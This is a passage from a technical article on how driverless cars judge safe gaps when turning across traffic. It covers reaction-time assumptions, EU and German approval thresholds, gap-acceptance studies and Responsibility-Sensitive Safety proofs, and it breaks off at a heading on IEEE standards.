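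The particular formula has weaker support. Its inputs and the response times correlate at only 0.55. Engström and colleagues tested it on four simulator experiments with average response times of 1.04 to 3.16 s. It explained 62% of the variation, but with only four data points, and its prediction for the slowest experiment was 0.8 s too short. They fitted no crossing conflicts, so the 1 s in the example is an extrapolation. They also left out five events in which the driver never responded. That is fair for a model of attentive drivers, but it means the formula should not be used to represent all drivers.

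### What the 1.5 s assumption buys

Regulators and road designers still have to assume a reaction time. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles. Its requirements for turning and crossing are based on a driver with priority who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but kept both values. A manufacturer may use other values if it documents them, supports them with data from vehicles in service and shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

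Different users assume different reaction times. US road designers use 2.5 s because they want sight lines that work for most drivers in most conditions. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's set of formulas for safe distances, includes response time as an input. The engineering association IEEE has a standard on the assumptions that such models should include.

| Assumed time | Source | What it describes |
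|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s, then 0.3 s to full braking | European Commission | The driverless vehicle's own emergency braking |
| 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time | Engström and colleagues | An attentive driver in a conflict |
| 0.7 s | Green | A driver ready to brake |
| 1.25 s | Green | A driver responding to brake lights |
| 1.5 s | Green | A driver surprised from the side |
| 1.5 s | European Commission | The driver with priority |
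| 2.5 s | National Academies, citing the US road design manual | Most drivers in most conditions |

The effect on the example turn is easy to calculate. A car with speed v that brakes at a constant rate β needs a distance of v²/(2β) to stop. At its original speed it would have covered that distance in v/(2β) seconds, so the driver can stop short of the conflict point if the time to collision is at least

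v/(2β) + reaction time

With v at 13.9 m/s and β at 3 m/s², the first term is 2.3 s.

| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop | Time to collision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 10 m | 42 m | 3.0 s |
| 1.5 s | 21 m | 53 m | 3.8 s |
| 2.5 s | 35 m | 67 m | 4.8 s |

Each extra second of reaction time adds one second to the time gap an oncoming driver needs to stop, whatever the speed. In the example, the oncoming car is 3.0 s away when the front of the driverless car enters the lane. If the driverless car broke down then, an oncoming driver who was ready to brake could just about stop in time, braking at 3 m/s², but one who needed 1.5 s to react could not.

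A driver using a phone is a harder case. If the driverless car stops across the lane when the oncoming car is 3.8 s, or 53 m, away, a driver who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 3 m/s² stops just short. If using a phone adds a full second to the reaction time, only 18 m remain for braking, and at 3 m/s² the oncoming car hits the driverless car at about 33 km/h. But few people brake that gently with a stopped car in front of them. At 5.3 m/s² the distracted driver still stops in time, and on dry asphalt, where 8 m/s² is possible, a driver could take 2.8 s to react and still stop. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the driver with the phone hits the driverless car at about 10 km/h.

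The 1.5 s value is enough to cover an ordinary delay from phone use because the braking assumed with it is mild. Green notes more generally that a reaction time means little without a corresponding deceleration. The European Commission applies its turning requirements to dry roads in good condition, where most of this braking reserve is available.

The reserve is too small for a driver who reads a message for three seconds. That driver travels 42 m before looking up, has 11 m left and hits the turning car without braking. Engström and colleagues had to set aside 14 of the 60 events they examined because the driver had looked away from the road, so such cases are not unusual. No fixed reaction time covers them. The only protection is a gap long enough that the oncoming driver does not have to react, plus some confidence that the turning car will not stop halfway.

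### The vehicle's own braking

The European Commission holds the driverless vehicle to much shorter times. It allows 0.1 s to start emergency braking and 0.3 s to reach full deceleration, which it sets at 6 m/s² for ordinary passenger vehicles. These values go into an equation for cut-ins, in which another road user moves more than 30 cm into the vehicle's lane. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is above a threshold, and this formula reproduces the regulation's thresholds:

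threshold = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed between the two vehicles, β is the deceleration, ρ is the 0.1 s starting delay and τ is the 0.3 s build-up. Only half of τ counts because braking with a force that rises steadily from zero takes about as much distance as not braking for half the time and braking fully for the other half.

| Speed difference | Threshold, seated and belted passengers | Threshold, standing or unbelted passengers |
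|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 0.74 s |
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 1.32 s |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 1.90 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 2.47 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.41 s | 3.05 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

If a driverless taxi is travelling at 50 km/h and a car pulls into its lane at 20 km/h, the taxi must avoid a collision whenever the gap is more than about 8 m. For a shuttle with standing passengers, the threshold is 16 m, because the regulation assumes braking at only 2.4 m/s² for cut-ins by other vehicles, so that people do not fall over. Below the threshold, the vehicle is not legally required to avoid the collision, though it may still be able to.

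The automated vehicle's 0.1 s and the human driver's 1.5 s start at different points, so they cannot be compared directly to conclude that the vehicle reacts fifteen times as fast. The 0.1 s runs from a lane intrusion to the start of braking. The requirement applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 s before cutting in, which gives the sensors and software time to find and track it. The sum of the two, 0.82 s, is a fairer comparison with a driver's total reaction time and is still well below most of the road measurements.

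### A longer time can be cautious or lenient

Assuming that other people react slowly makes an automated vehicle more careful. In the turning example, raising the assumed reaction time from 1.5 to 2.5 s requires the vehicle to leave another second, or 14 m, in front of the oncoming driver.

Assuming a longer reaction time makes a reference driver model more lenient. Engineers use these models to judge whether an attentive human could have avoided a given crash. Suppose a human-driven car turns across the path of an automated vehicle doing 50 km/h and blocks its lane 30 m ahead. A reference driver who reacts in 0.7 s and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 26 m. With a reaction time of 1.5 s, the reference driver hits the car at 33 km/h, and with 2.5 s the driver has no time to brake. An automated vehicle that hit the same car at 20 km/h would do worse than the first driver but better than the other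 two. An automated vehicle that met the EU's braking figures would have stopped in about 20 m.

A cautious engineer should therefore assume a long reaction time for the people around the vehicle and a short one for the human driver whose performance it has to match. Using one realistic average for both makes the vehicle leave too little margin around slow drivers and makes the test too easy.

Waymo has a stake in the second choice because it judges its cars against its own reference driver model, NIEON (a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict). *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) applies that model to reconstructed fatal collisions. For the example turn, the response formula gives a stricter figure than 1.5 s, which counts in the company's favour. It is more lenient in conflicts that build up slowly. A ramp-up of 3.6 s, as in one of the simulator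 experiments, gives a response time of 2.3 s, although a careful driver might have eased off the accelerator long before that. Engström and colleagues acknowledge that their formula cannot represent such early responses. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, built with Delft University of Technology, which Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) describe in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. This model can include early responses, and a reference driver who slows down early is harder for an automated vehicle to beat.

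## Safe gaps for turning and crossing

A driverless car waiting to turn left needs a gap long enough to cross, with time to spare in case something goes wrong. Published figures for this gap range from about 4 s to more than 8 s. Much of the variation arises because studies measure different things.

### Four measures of one turn

In the example turn, the oncoming car is 6.0 s away when the driverless car could start, so the gap offered is 6.0 s. It becomes an accepted gap only if the driverless car goes. Engineers estimate the critical gap, the shortest gap that a typical driver would accept, from many drivers' decisions. The margin left after the turn is the post-encroachment time, here 1.8 s.

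The margin depends on both the gap and how quickly the turning vehicle clears the lane. In the same 6 s gap, a driver who was already rolling and cleared the lane in 3 s would have 3 s to spare, while a truck that took 6 s would have none. Figures for the gaps people accept are therefore of little use to an automated vehicle unless the time it needs to clear the lane is subtracted.

### Estimating the critical gap

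Researchers can observe only limits on a driver's critical gap, the shortest gap that driver would take. If a driver lets gaps of 2.5 and 4.0 s go by and then turns in a gap of 6.5 s, the critical gap lies between 4.0 and 6.5 s.

The simplest method pools every decision at a site and fits a curve for the probability that a driver accepts a gap of t seconds:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·t)))

The critical gap is the value of t at which P is one half, or −a/b. This is easy to calculate, but a driver who rejects ten gaps before accepting one enters the calculation eleven times, so cautious drivers get too much weight and the estimate tends to be too long. Traffic engineers often prefer a maximum likelihood method, which counts each driver once. It assumes that critical gaps vary across the population with a distribution F, usually log-normal. A driver whose longest rejected gap was r and whose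 accepted gap was g contributes the probability F(g) − F(r), and the engineer picks the mean and spread that maximize the product of these probabilities.

The standard American gap values come from the Highway Capacity Manual, which engineers use to predict how much traffic a junction can carry. *Unsignalized Intersections* explains that its method for stop-controlled junctions rests on gap acceptance theory, because drivers at a stop sign get no signal to go and must judge the gap themselves. *CUBE CONNECT Edition Help*, the guide to Bentley's traffic modelling program, gives the manual's base critical gap for a left turn off the major road as 4.1 s, which the program then adjusts for the junction's layout.

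Road designers use longer gaps because they have to decide how far a waiting driver must be able to see, and a sight line that suits only the average driver is too short for many others. TxDOT's *Case F-Left turns from the major road*, from the Texas transport department's design manual, allows 5.5 s for a car, 6.5 s for a single-unit truck and 7.5 s for a combination truck. A car needs another 0.5 s for each extra lane it crosses. At 50 km/h, an oncoming vehicle covers 76 m in 5.5 s, so the turning driver must be able to see that far. For a left turn out of a side street with a stop sign, TxDOT's *Case B-Intersections with stop control on the minor road* allows a car 7.5 s, since the driver must also get up to speed in front of traffic in the new lane.

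Drivers differ widely in the gaps they accept. Junghans and colleagues cite work by Ragland and colleagues in which acceptable gaps for left turns ranged from 3 to 12 s. They also cite a simulation-based study by Zhou and colleagues in which half of the drivers accepted a gap of about 5 s. Among drivers who had already rejected 15 gaps, half accepted a gap of about 4 s.

A designer should not give the driverless car the 4.1 s value, because the car in the example takes 4.2 s to clear the conflict point. Its tail would still be in the lane when the oncoming car arrived. Human drivers can accept such short gaps partly because many are already rolling when the gap opens and oncoming drivers ease off the accelerator for them.

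### The EU rule

The European Commission covers turning and crossing in one short passage of its approval rules for driverless vehicles (Annex III, Part 1, point 1.3). The passage applies where no more specific traffic rule exists. Its starting point is that traffic with priority "should not have to decelerate". It then sets a minimum time to collision for that traffic, which must never fall below a threshold. The Official Journal of the European Union (2022) prints the formulas:

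| Situation | Traffic with priority | Threshold for its time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Merging after a turn | Approaching from behind in the new lane | (v_e + v_a)/(2β) + ρ |
| Turning across oncoming traffic | Oncoming | v_c/(2β) + ρ |
| Crossing a road | From either side | v_c/(2β) + ρ |

Here v_e is the speed of the automated vehicle, v_a and v_c are the speeds of the vehicles with priority, β is the hardest braking they should have to do under the rule (3 m/s²), and ρ is their reaction time (1.5 s). The European Commission did not change the formulas in its March 2026 amendment.

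The minimum safe gap for turning or crossing gives an oncoming driver just enough time to react and brake to a halt at 3 m/s² if the turning or crossing car suddenly stopped in the lane. At 50 km/h, this gap is about 3.8 s, or 53 m.

A car can break down at any point in its turn, so the threshold should hold until the turning car is out of the lane. The gap at the start must equal the time needed to clear the conflict point plus the threshold. A car that clears it in 3 s needs a gap of 6.8 s, or 95 m at 50 km/h. The driverless car in the example starts from rest and takes 4.2 s, so it needs 8.0 s, or 111 m.

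| Oncoming speed | Threshold | Gap at the start, 3 s to clear | Gap at the start, 4.2 s to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.9 s, 24 m | 5.9 s, 49 m | 7.1 s, 59 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.8 s, 53 m | 6.8 s, 95 m | 8.0 s, 111 m |
| 60 km/h | 4.3 s, 71 m | 7.3 s, 121 m | 8.5 s, 141 m |

Doubling the oncoming speed from 30 to 60 km/h adds only 1.4 s to the gap threshold but roughly triples the distance the sensors must cover.

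With its gap of 6.0 s and margin of 1.8 s, the example turn breaks the rule.

A manufacturer could argue from the wording that the threshold applies only until the car's nose enters the lane, which would cut the required gap in the example from 8.0 to 6.8 s, though the word "never" supports the stricter reading. It is also unclear when the threshold applies at all. For turns across oncoming traffic, the regulation introduces it with the words "if justified by the traffic density", as though it were a concession for busy roads. It is not a concession, because an oncoming driver who still has 3.8 s left when the turning car has gone never needs to brake. Read literally, the text would allow a turn with 1 s to spare on a quiet road, where nobody has to slow down, and forbid it on a busy one. The Commission presumably did not intend that, so it is sensible to apply the threshold everywhere.

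An earlier draft of the rule required the driving system to be "cautious with right of way at intersections", a phrase that *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) criticized as undefined. The analysis proposed requiring a yielding vehicle to be able to stop before it enters the priority lane. The final rule instead depends on whether the other driver can stop. A careful design would check both, because the yielding vehicle's own brakes are the better protection until it reaches the lane, and after that only the oncoming driver's brakes help.

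### Merging

The merging formula contains the automated vehicle's own speed, with a plus sign that looks like a misprint. When two cars travel in the same direction, the one behind only has to lose the difference in speed, so one would expect v_a − v_e in the numerator. The plus sign makes more sense as a distance. Multiplying the threshold by the closing speed, v_a − v_e, gives

distance = (v_a² − v_e²)/(2β) + ρ(v_a − v_e)

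The first term is the distance the approaching car travels while slowing from v_a to v_e. The formula leaves out the distance the driverless car moves forward during that time, so the required gap includes an unstated margin of v_e(v_a − v_e)/β. The regulation gives no derivation, so this explanation is a reconstruction, but it reproduces the formula exactly.

If the driverless car enters the new lane at 6 m/s and another car is coming up behind at 50 km/h, the threshold is 4.8 s and the required distance is 38 m, including a 16 m reserve. If the driverless car is stationary, the formula becomes the crossing formula and the required distance rises to 53 m, so merging slowly requires a longer distance. The Texas design gap of 7.5 s is long enough, because a car that starts with that gap and enters the lane 3 s later at 6 m/s has about 57 m between its rear bumper and the car behind, compared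 with the 38 m required.

In the example turn, the lights hold back traffic on the side street, so merging matters only if an oncoming driver, who also has priority, turns right into the same street.

### Germany's three seconds

Germany's ordinance on driverless vehicles, written at about the same time, sets a flat minimum time to collision of 3 s for oncoming and crossing traffic with priority (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2022). Manufacturers may depart from it if they justify and document their reasons.

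The German threshold is fixed at 3 s, while the EU threshold rises with the oncoming car's speed and reaches 3 s at 32 km/h. The German value is therefore stricter below that speed and the EU value above it. If the turning car stops in the lane when a car at 50 km/h is 3 s away, the oncoming driver has to brake at 4.6 m/s² after a reaction time of 1.5 s. At 60 km/h, the driver has to brake at 5.6 m/s², which is possible on a dry road but close to the limit on a wet one. A fixed threshold is easier to test, but it gives the least protection on the fastest roads.

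### What drivers and automated vehicles do

The best large dataset of human decisions about unprotected left turns comes from Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for automated vehicles. In *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship*, Peng, Zhu and Lenneman (2022) used a public traffic camera above one intersection in Jackson, Wyoming. They trained a neural network to detect vehicles and kept only the periods when a flashing yellow light left the decision to the driver. The dataset contains more than 5,000 accepted or rejected gaps, about 2,000 of them from snowy days and none from night-time.

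Peng and colleagues found that distance predicted drivers' choices better than the time gap, classifying 89.8% of decisions correctly against 83.3%. They had expected the time gap to predict best, as most earlier work assumes. In similar data from roundabouts, time and distance along the curve did equally well. They suggest that drivers at a roundabout can judge other cars' speed because they see them move across their field of view, while an oncoming car mostly gets bigger. The finding comes from one intersection, but it agrees with the simulator experiment by Bontje and Zgonnikov, in which drivers preferred the farther car even when it was going faster.

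A person who judges by distance leaves less time as the traffic gets faster. A driver who goes whenever the oncoming car is at least 80 m away accepts gaps as short as 5.8 s at 50 km/h but 4.1 s at 70 km/h. The EU threshold rises over the same speeds, from 3.8 to 4.7 s. Peng and colleagues suggest something close to copying human choices as a way for automated vehicles to blend in with local traffic. A vehicle that copied those choices closely would also copy this mistake unless its designers removed it.

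In Jackson, drivers who crept forward accepted shorter gaps than those who had stopped. Peng and colleagues call these drivers more aggressive, but their cars' existing motion may explain part of the difference. A car that enters the example turn at 6 m/s clears the conflict point in 2.7 s, compared with 4.2 s from rest, so it can use a gap 1.5 s shorter and leave the same margin. It can also still stop within 6 m by braking at 3 m/s². How long drivers had been waiting had no noticeable effect, whereas accepted gaps shrank with waiting in the study by Zhou and colleagues. A camera that records only the current yellow phase may miss earlier frustration, or the simulation may have exaggerated the effect of frustration.

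For the Braunschweig trial, Junghans and colleagues report a median of 1.54 s for the gaps that human drivers accepted and 6.27 s for those they rejected. These medians are almost certainly swapped, because the drivers typically needed 2.8 s just to reach the conflict point. If so, the typical accepted gap was about 6.3 s, close to the one in the example. The median human margin was 1.73 s, less than half the margin that the EU threshold implies at 50 km/h.

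The test car refused gaps of up to about 8 s, which was correct by the standard of the EU rule, although that rule did not exist when the trial took place in 2019. The car needed about 5.3 s to get clear, so the rule would have required a gap of 9.1 s, or 127 m. The car also treated every oncoming lane as occupied whenever a vehicle was in any of them, and it always stopped at a fixed position on its map, while human drivers kept rolling when they saw a usable gap.

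These numbers come together if the same driverless car, with its 4.2 s crossing time, uses each gap in front of a car doing 50 km/h:

| Gap at the start | Distance | Basis | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 s | 57 m | Critical gap, from Bentley | None |
| 5.5 s | 76 m | Sight-distance design, from TxDOT | 1.3 s |
| 6.0 s | 83 m | The example turn | 1.8 s |
| 7.2 s | 100 m | German 3 s minimum, from the Bundesministerium der Justiz | 3.0 s |
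| 8.0 s | 111 m | EU threshold, from the European Commission | 3.8 s |

Designers can shorten the gap a car needs without reducing the margin by making the car cross faster. Accelerating at 3 m/s² to the same 6 m/s would save half a second. The German ordinance normally limits vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers to 2.4 m/s², so they usually could not accelerate this hard.

### An oncoming car that speeds up

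Suppose the driverless car waits for the full 8.0 s gap and the oncoming driver then accelerates at 1 m/s². The oncoming car arrives after 6.5 s, which cuts the margin from 3.8 to 2.3 s. The cars still do not collide, but the margin no longer protects against a breakdown. When the driverless car's tail leaves the lane, the oncoming car is 44 m away and travelling at 65 km/h. A driver who takes 1.5 s to react cannot stop in that distance, even on a dry road.

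To maintain the threshold through such an acceleration, the driverless car would have to start with a gap of 149 m, or 10.7 s. Requiring this gap for every turn seems excessive, since most oncoming drivers hold their speed. A less restrictive precaution is to keep monitoring the oncoming car during the turn. For the first 2.3 s, the driverless car can still stop short of the lane with gentle braking, and by then the oncoming car has gained about 8 km/h, which radar should detect. If the acceleration begins later, the driverless car is committed to the turn, but the acceleration has less time to reduce the margin.

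An oncoming driver who is already speeding is an easier case, provided the software uses the measured speed. At 70 km/h, the example turn needs a gap of 8.9 s, or 174 m. The EU formula uses the other vehicle's actual speed. For merging, the German ordinance allows the speed limit to be used instead, which underestimates the gap needed when the other driver is speeding.

### Wet and snowy roads

The EU passage covers only dry roads, but its formula still holds in ordinary rain. An oncoming driver can brake at 3 m/s² on wet asphalt, though with less spare braking capacity to make up for a late reaction.

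Snow lengthens both times in the sum. If the oncoming car can brake at only 2 m/s², the threshold at 50 km/h rises to 5.0 s. If the driverless car can accelerate at only 1 m/s² without spinning its wheels, it takes 5.7 s to clear the conflict point. It then needs a gap of 10.6 s, or 148 m, and snow also shortens the range of its sensors. The German ordinance explicitly requires a vehicle to choose its path and speed so that it still meets the requirements in bad conditions, and to stop if it cannot. Human drivers seem to adapt much less. Snow had no noticeable effect on the gaps that drivers accepted in Jackson, although if the oncoming traffic was slower on those days, the same distance would have given them more time.

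### A second lane out of sight

With two oncoming lanes, the driverless car must cross about 3.5 m more. That adds 0.6 s, close to the Texas allowance of 0.5 s, and raises the gap needed in the far lane to 8.6 s, or 119 m. This calculation is simple when the sensors can see both lanes.

A driverless car turning left often cannot see all the oncoming traffic, for instance when a truck in the nearer oncoming lane is waiting to make its own left turn. Suppose the truck hides everything in the far lane beyond 40 m. A car just out of sight at 50 km/h would be 2.9 s away, which is already below the threshold for a safe gap. Calculating the gap requires a speed and a distance, which the software does not have for a vehicle its sensors have not detected. The software therefore has to assume there is a vehicle at the edge of what it can see and apply the threshold to that. In practice, the car creeps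 forward for a better view or waits until the truck has gone.

### No gap long enough

On a busy street the required gap may hardly ever appear. If oncoming cars arrive at random at a rate of q per second, the average wait for a gap of at least T seconds is

(e^(qT) − qT − 1)/q

| Oncoming cars per hour | Average wait for 4.1 s | Average wait for 6.0 s | Average wait for 8.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
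| 600 | 1.8 s | 4.3 s | 8.8 s |
| 900 | 3.0 s | 7.9 s | 17.6 s |
| 1,200 | 4.7 s | 13.2 s | 32.2 s |

Traffic near signals comes in bunches, so these figures are rough, but they show how quickly the wait grows with the gap required. At 1,200 cars an hour, a driver who accepts a 4.1 s gap hardly waits, while a car that requires 8.0 s may wait through a whole green phase. Peng and colleagues report many complaints in Phoenix and San Francisco about automated vehicles taking too long to make such turns. Waiting also creates safety risks.

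The driverless car can usually turn at the end of the green phase, when oncoming drivers brake for the light. The threshold works well here. If an oncoming car brakes at 3 m/s² to stop at a line 15 m before the conflict point, then at speed v it is 15 + v²/6 metres from that point. Its time to collision is 15/v + v/6 seconds, and the threshold is 1.5 + v/6. The v/6 terms cancel, so the driverless car may go once 15/v reaches 1.5, when the oncoming car has slowed to 10 m/s (36 km/h). The driverless car can wait until it measures this drop in speed instead of assuming from the colour of the light that the other driver will stop. That false assumption is behind many left-turn crashes at signals. If several lanes of traffic have to stop first, only one or two cars may get through in each cycle, and an operator may do better to route its vehicles around that turn.

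### A crosswalk that fills during the turn

The calculations above assume that the turning car clears the lane on time. In the example, its front reaches the crosswalk 3.8 s after it sets off, and its rear leaves a 3 m wide crosswalk after about 5.2 s. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 7 m in 5.2 s, so anyone within 7 m of the car's path when it sets off could end up in front of it, including people still on the pavement who have not decided to cross.

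If someone steps out 3.3 s into the turn and the driverless car stops with its rear still in the lane, the danger depends on the size of the original gap. An oncoming driver who starts braking 1.5 s after the driverless car begins to slow must brake at 5.8 m/s² if the gap was 6.0 s, but only 2.2 m/s² if it was 8.0 s. Braking at 5.8 m/s² is an emergency stop that would fail on many wet roads, while most passengers would barely notice braking at 2.2 m/s².

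Even with a longer gap, the driverless car needs to check the crosswalk before setting off. A group of pedestrians that takes 5 s to pass would hold the car in the lane for 5 s. To maintain the threshold throughout that time, the car would need a gap of about 13 s, or 180 m, which few urban streets offer. When people are near the kerb, it is better for the car to wait behind the conflict point until it can drive through the lane and the crosswalk in one movement.

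## Which mistakes by others a vehicle must plan for

A driverless car would never enter the intersection if it planned for everything an oncoming driver could physically do in the next six seconds, such as flooring the accelerator, swerving across the centre line or stopping dead. But if it assumed that everyone would obey the rules, it would have no protection against people who break them.

*Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Da, 2022) shows that planning for everything another car could do can prevent an automated vehicle from overtaking a slow car in the next lane. The vehicle's software works out every place the slow car could reach. Because that car might change lanes, speed up or brake, the places it could reach within a few seconds cover the whole road ahead. The automated vehicle therefore has to brake and follow the slow car, although the two are in different lanes.

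A vehicle cannot rely on other drivers to obey the rules either. For a year, detectors at an intersection in North Bethesda, Maryland, recorded drivers running red lights. From these records, *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) estimates that somebody ran the light on the northbound approach at about one in three changes to red just after noon, and at about one in nine shortly after 4 a.m.

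### Who decides what is foreseeable

Engineers and regulators call behaviour reasonably foreseeable when it is possible and happens often enough that a designer must plan for it. Red-light running at noon in North Bethesda clearly meets this definition. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives an example that clearly doesn't, a comet that stops the car ahead. A lot of other behaviour is rare but does happen, such as a driver coming through a red light on the wrong side of the road, and there is no agreed frequency above which a designer must plan for it.

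A fleet encounters rare mistakes far more often than a single driver does. Someone who crosses 20 intersections a day needs 137 years to cross a million, so most people never encounter a mistake that other drivers make once in a million crossings. A fleet that makes a million crossings a day encounters it about once a day. Designers who rely on their own driving experience will therefore plan for too few kinds of mistakes.

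Several parties help decide which mistakes a vehicle must plan for. Regulators set some values, such as the reaction time and braking that the EU rules assume for a driver with priority. Standards bodies list the kinds of behaviour to consider. The manufacturer chooses most of the remaining values, and regulators and courts may examine its choices after a crash.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

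Researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, proposed a way to draw the line in 2017. Their framework, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from five principles of decent driving:

- do not hit the car in front;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- treat priority as something others give you, which you may not take;
- be careful where you cannot see far;
- avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another one.

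An automated vehicle must follow these principles and may assume that other road users follow them too. Safety cannot be proved without some assumption of this kind, because even a perfect driver could not escape cars closing in from all sides.

A driverless car with a green light may assume that cross traffic will stop, since it would otherwise have to halt at every green light. But if it sees that a driver is not going to stop, it may not drive on into the collision just because it has the green light. When turning left, it may not force an oncoming driver to give way by nosing into the driver's lane.

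To turn the principles into something a computer can check, RSS pairs a condition with a response for each traffic situation. The condition uses only what the vehicle can measure now, such as positions and speeds. The response is what the vehicle does when the condition is about to fail, usually braking until it stops. Engineers must then prove that if the condition holds when the response begins, no collision follows.

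The basic example is a car following another in one lane. The rear car must keep at least this distance (or zero, if the result is negative):

distance = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time, b is how hard it then brakes, and B is the hardest the front car might brake. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, assuming it accelerates at a the whole time. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

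The proof starts from the worst case, in which the front driver brakes at B and the rear car accelerates throughout its response time. When b is smaller than B, the cars are closest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, so checking those two moments is enough. If the rear car braked harder than the front one, the cars could be closest at some moment in between, and the formula would not cover that moment.

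Hasuo gives example values of 0.3 s, 2 m/s², 4 m/s² and 8 m/s² for ρ, a, b and B. With both cars at 50 km/h, the rear car must stay 18 m behind. Changing one value at a time moves the answer a long way:

| Values | Distance required at 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| Hasuo's example values | 18 m |
| Response time 1.5 s instead of 0.3 s | 47 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 10 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² instead of 8 | 14 m |

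### A proof for the turn across traffic

Intersections are harder to analyse than a single lane because either car may reach the conflict point first, and what one driver does depends on what the other has done. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) presents the first formal framework for proving safety at intersections. It analyses a car turning right across oncoming traffic when both have a green light. The turn is to the right because Japan drives on the left, but otherwise it matches the example turn.

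One study looked for the positions and speeds from which the turning car could brake as hard as possible without a collision. The model tracks each car's position, speed and response timer. The oncoming driver may accelerate, cruise or brake freely, and has to respond only once the turning car has entered the conflict zone. A computer program worked backwards from every state in which both cars are in the zone to find the states that lead there, and returned a condition that excludes all of these states. This took a couple of minutes and a few simple hints from the researchers.

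Haydon and colleagues then simulated 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds, each with eight behaviours by the oncoming driver. The 2,296 combinations that met the condition produced no collisions. Of the 620 that failed it, 558 led to a collision with at least one of the eight behaviours and 62 never did, so about a tenth of the failures were false alarms. The result confirms the mathematics and shows that the condition is not wildly cautious, but it could not have exposed a wrong assumption because the simulator used the same assumptions as the proof.

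With their constants, the example turn shows why braking cannot be the only response. Both cars respond after 0.3 s and brake at 5 m/s², and the oncoming driver may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². For the first 2.3 s, the driverless car can brake and stop short of the conflict point, whatever the other driver does. If it starts braking at 2.4 s, its nose stops half a metre past that point. When the nose crosses the point, an oncoming driver who has held 50 km/h is 39 m away and needs 24 m to stop, but one who has been accelerating since the start is 28 m away, doing 73 km/h, and needs nearly 50 m.

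After 2.3 s, braking is no longer provably safe, but driving on is. The driverless car's tail leaves the conflict point after 4.2 s, when even the accelerating car is still 7 or 8 m away from it. That gap of about a third of a second would be too short under the EU rule, but in this kind of proof a near miss counts as safe. Driving on also requires an empty crosswalk, so if a pedestrian steps out after 2.4 s, neither response is provably safe.

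Haydon and colleagues suggest cataloguing responses, each with its own condition, so that the vehicle can choose one whose condition holds. The software would then have to refuse any movement that could leave the vehicle with no such response. For the example turn, it would have to check the crosswalk and the gap together within 2.3 s.

### Objections to the proofs

The most common objection to RSS is that its results depend entirely on the parameters, and the intersection proof shows this. Haydon and colleagues used a response time of 0.3 s for both cars. That is reasonable for a computer but not for the oncoming driver, for whom Shetty and colleagues allow 0.7 to 2.5 s. With a response time of 1.5 s, a driver who has held 50 km/h needs 40 m to stop instead of 24 m. Only 39 m is available, so the turn that passed with 0.3 s now fails.

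Defenders can reply that the proof still holds, since anyone can rerun the method assuming a slower driver. They can also say that every driving system contains assumptions like these, and that in a system trained on recorded driving they are spread among millions of learned values, where nobody can dispute them. This is a good reply, but explicit assumptions help the public little unless companies publish the values they use.

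The proofs also assume the vehicle's measurements are correct. Researchers have extended the rules to tolerate errors in position, and Hasuo lists ways to detect unreliable perception, such as using the confidence scores of the neural networks that recognise objects or looking for disagreement between sensors. A margin for measurement error helps when radar places a car 3 m too far away, but not when the software has failed to detect a cyclist, because there is no measured position to add the margin to.

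Another weakness is incomplete coverage, because each traffic situation needs its own rule and proof. Haydon and colleagues mention a test in which a simulator's driving software behaved dangerously at an intersection, even with a published library of RSS rules as a safeguard. The rule in use was essentially the one for following a car in a lane. Hasuo's approach wraps the rules around a complex driving system, which drives as long as a condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a simpler controller takes over and carries out the proven response. Situations without a rule still depend on the complex system alone, but the proven cases stay protected.

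A deeper objection is that, as Da observes, planners that assume lawful behaviour cannot guarantee that they will avoid collisions, only that they will not be at fault. Hasuo reaches the same conclusion but treats it as an advantage, because a manufacturer wants to know where its liability ends. For a passenger, it matters much less who was to blame. The fifth principle answers this objection by requiring the vehicle to avoid any crash it can, including one that somebody else started. However, the principle is informal, and nobody has a general formula for deciding when a vehicle can avoid a crash.

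Shetty and colleagues doubt that worst-case rules are practical in dense traffic. As a partial solution, Da proposes proving that the vehicle's reactions are safe instead of its planned path. A planner typically produces a path for the next ten seconds, carries out the first tenth of a second and plans again. Requiring the last seconds of each path to avoid everything other drivers might do by then makes little sense, because the vehicle will replan before it reaches them. Da instead requires a strategy with a safe path for each possible future. Two of these paths may differ only after the futures have begun to differ and the sensors have had time to detect the difference.

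In the example turn, this allows the driverless car to set off even though the oncoming driver might accelerate, as long as it can still stop after seeing the driver do so. Da, of the automated driving company QCraft, tested the approach in simulated left turns, merges and other urban situations and found that it made progress where stricter planners got stuck, with better safety. The proof holds only while the sensors keep working, and a car that loses them partway through has to fall back on a cruder method.

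### What the IEEE standards require

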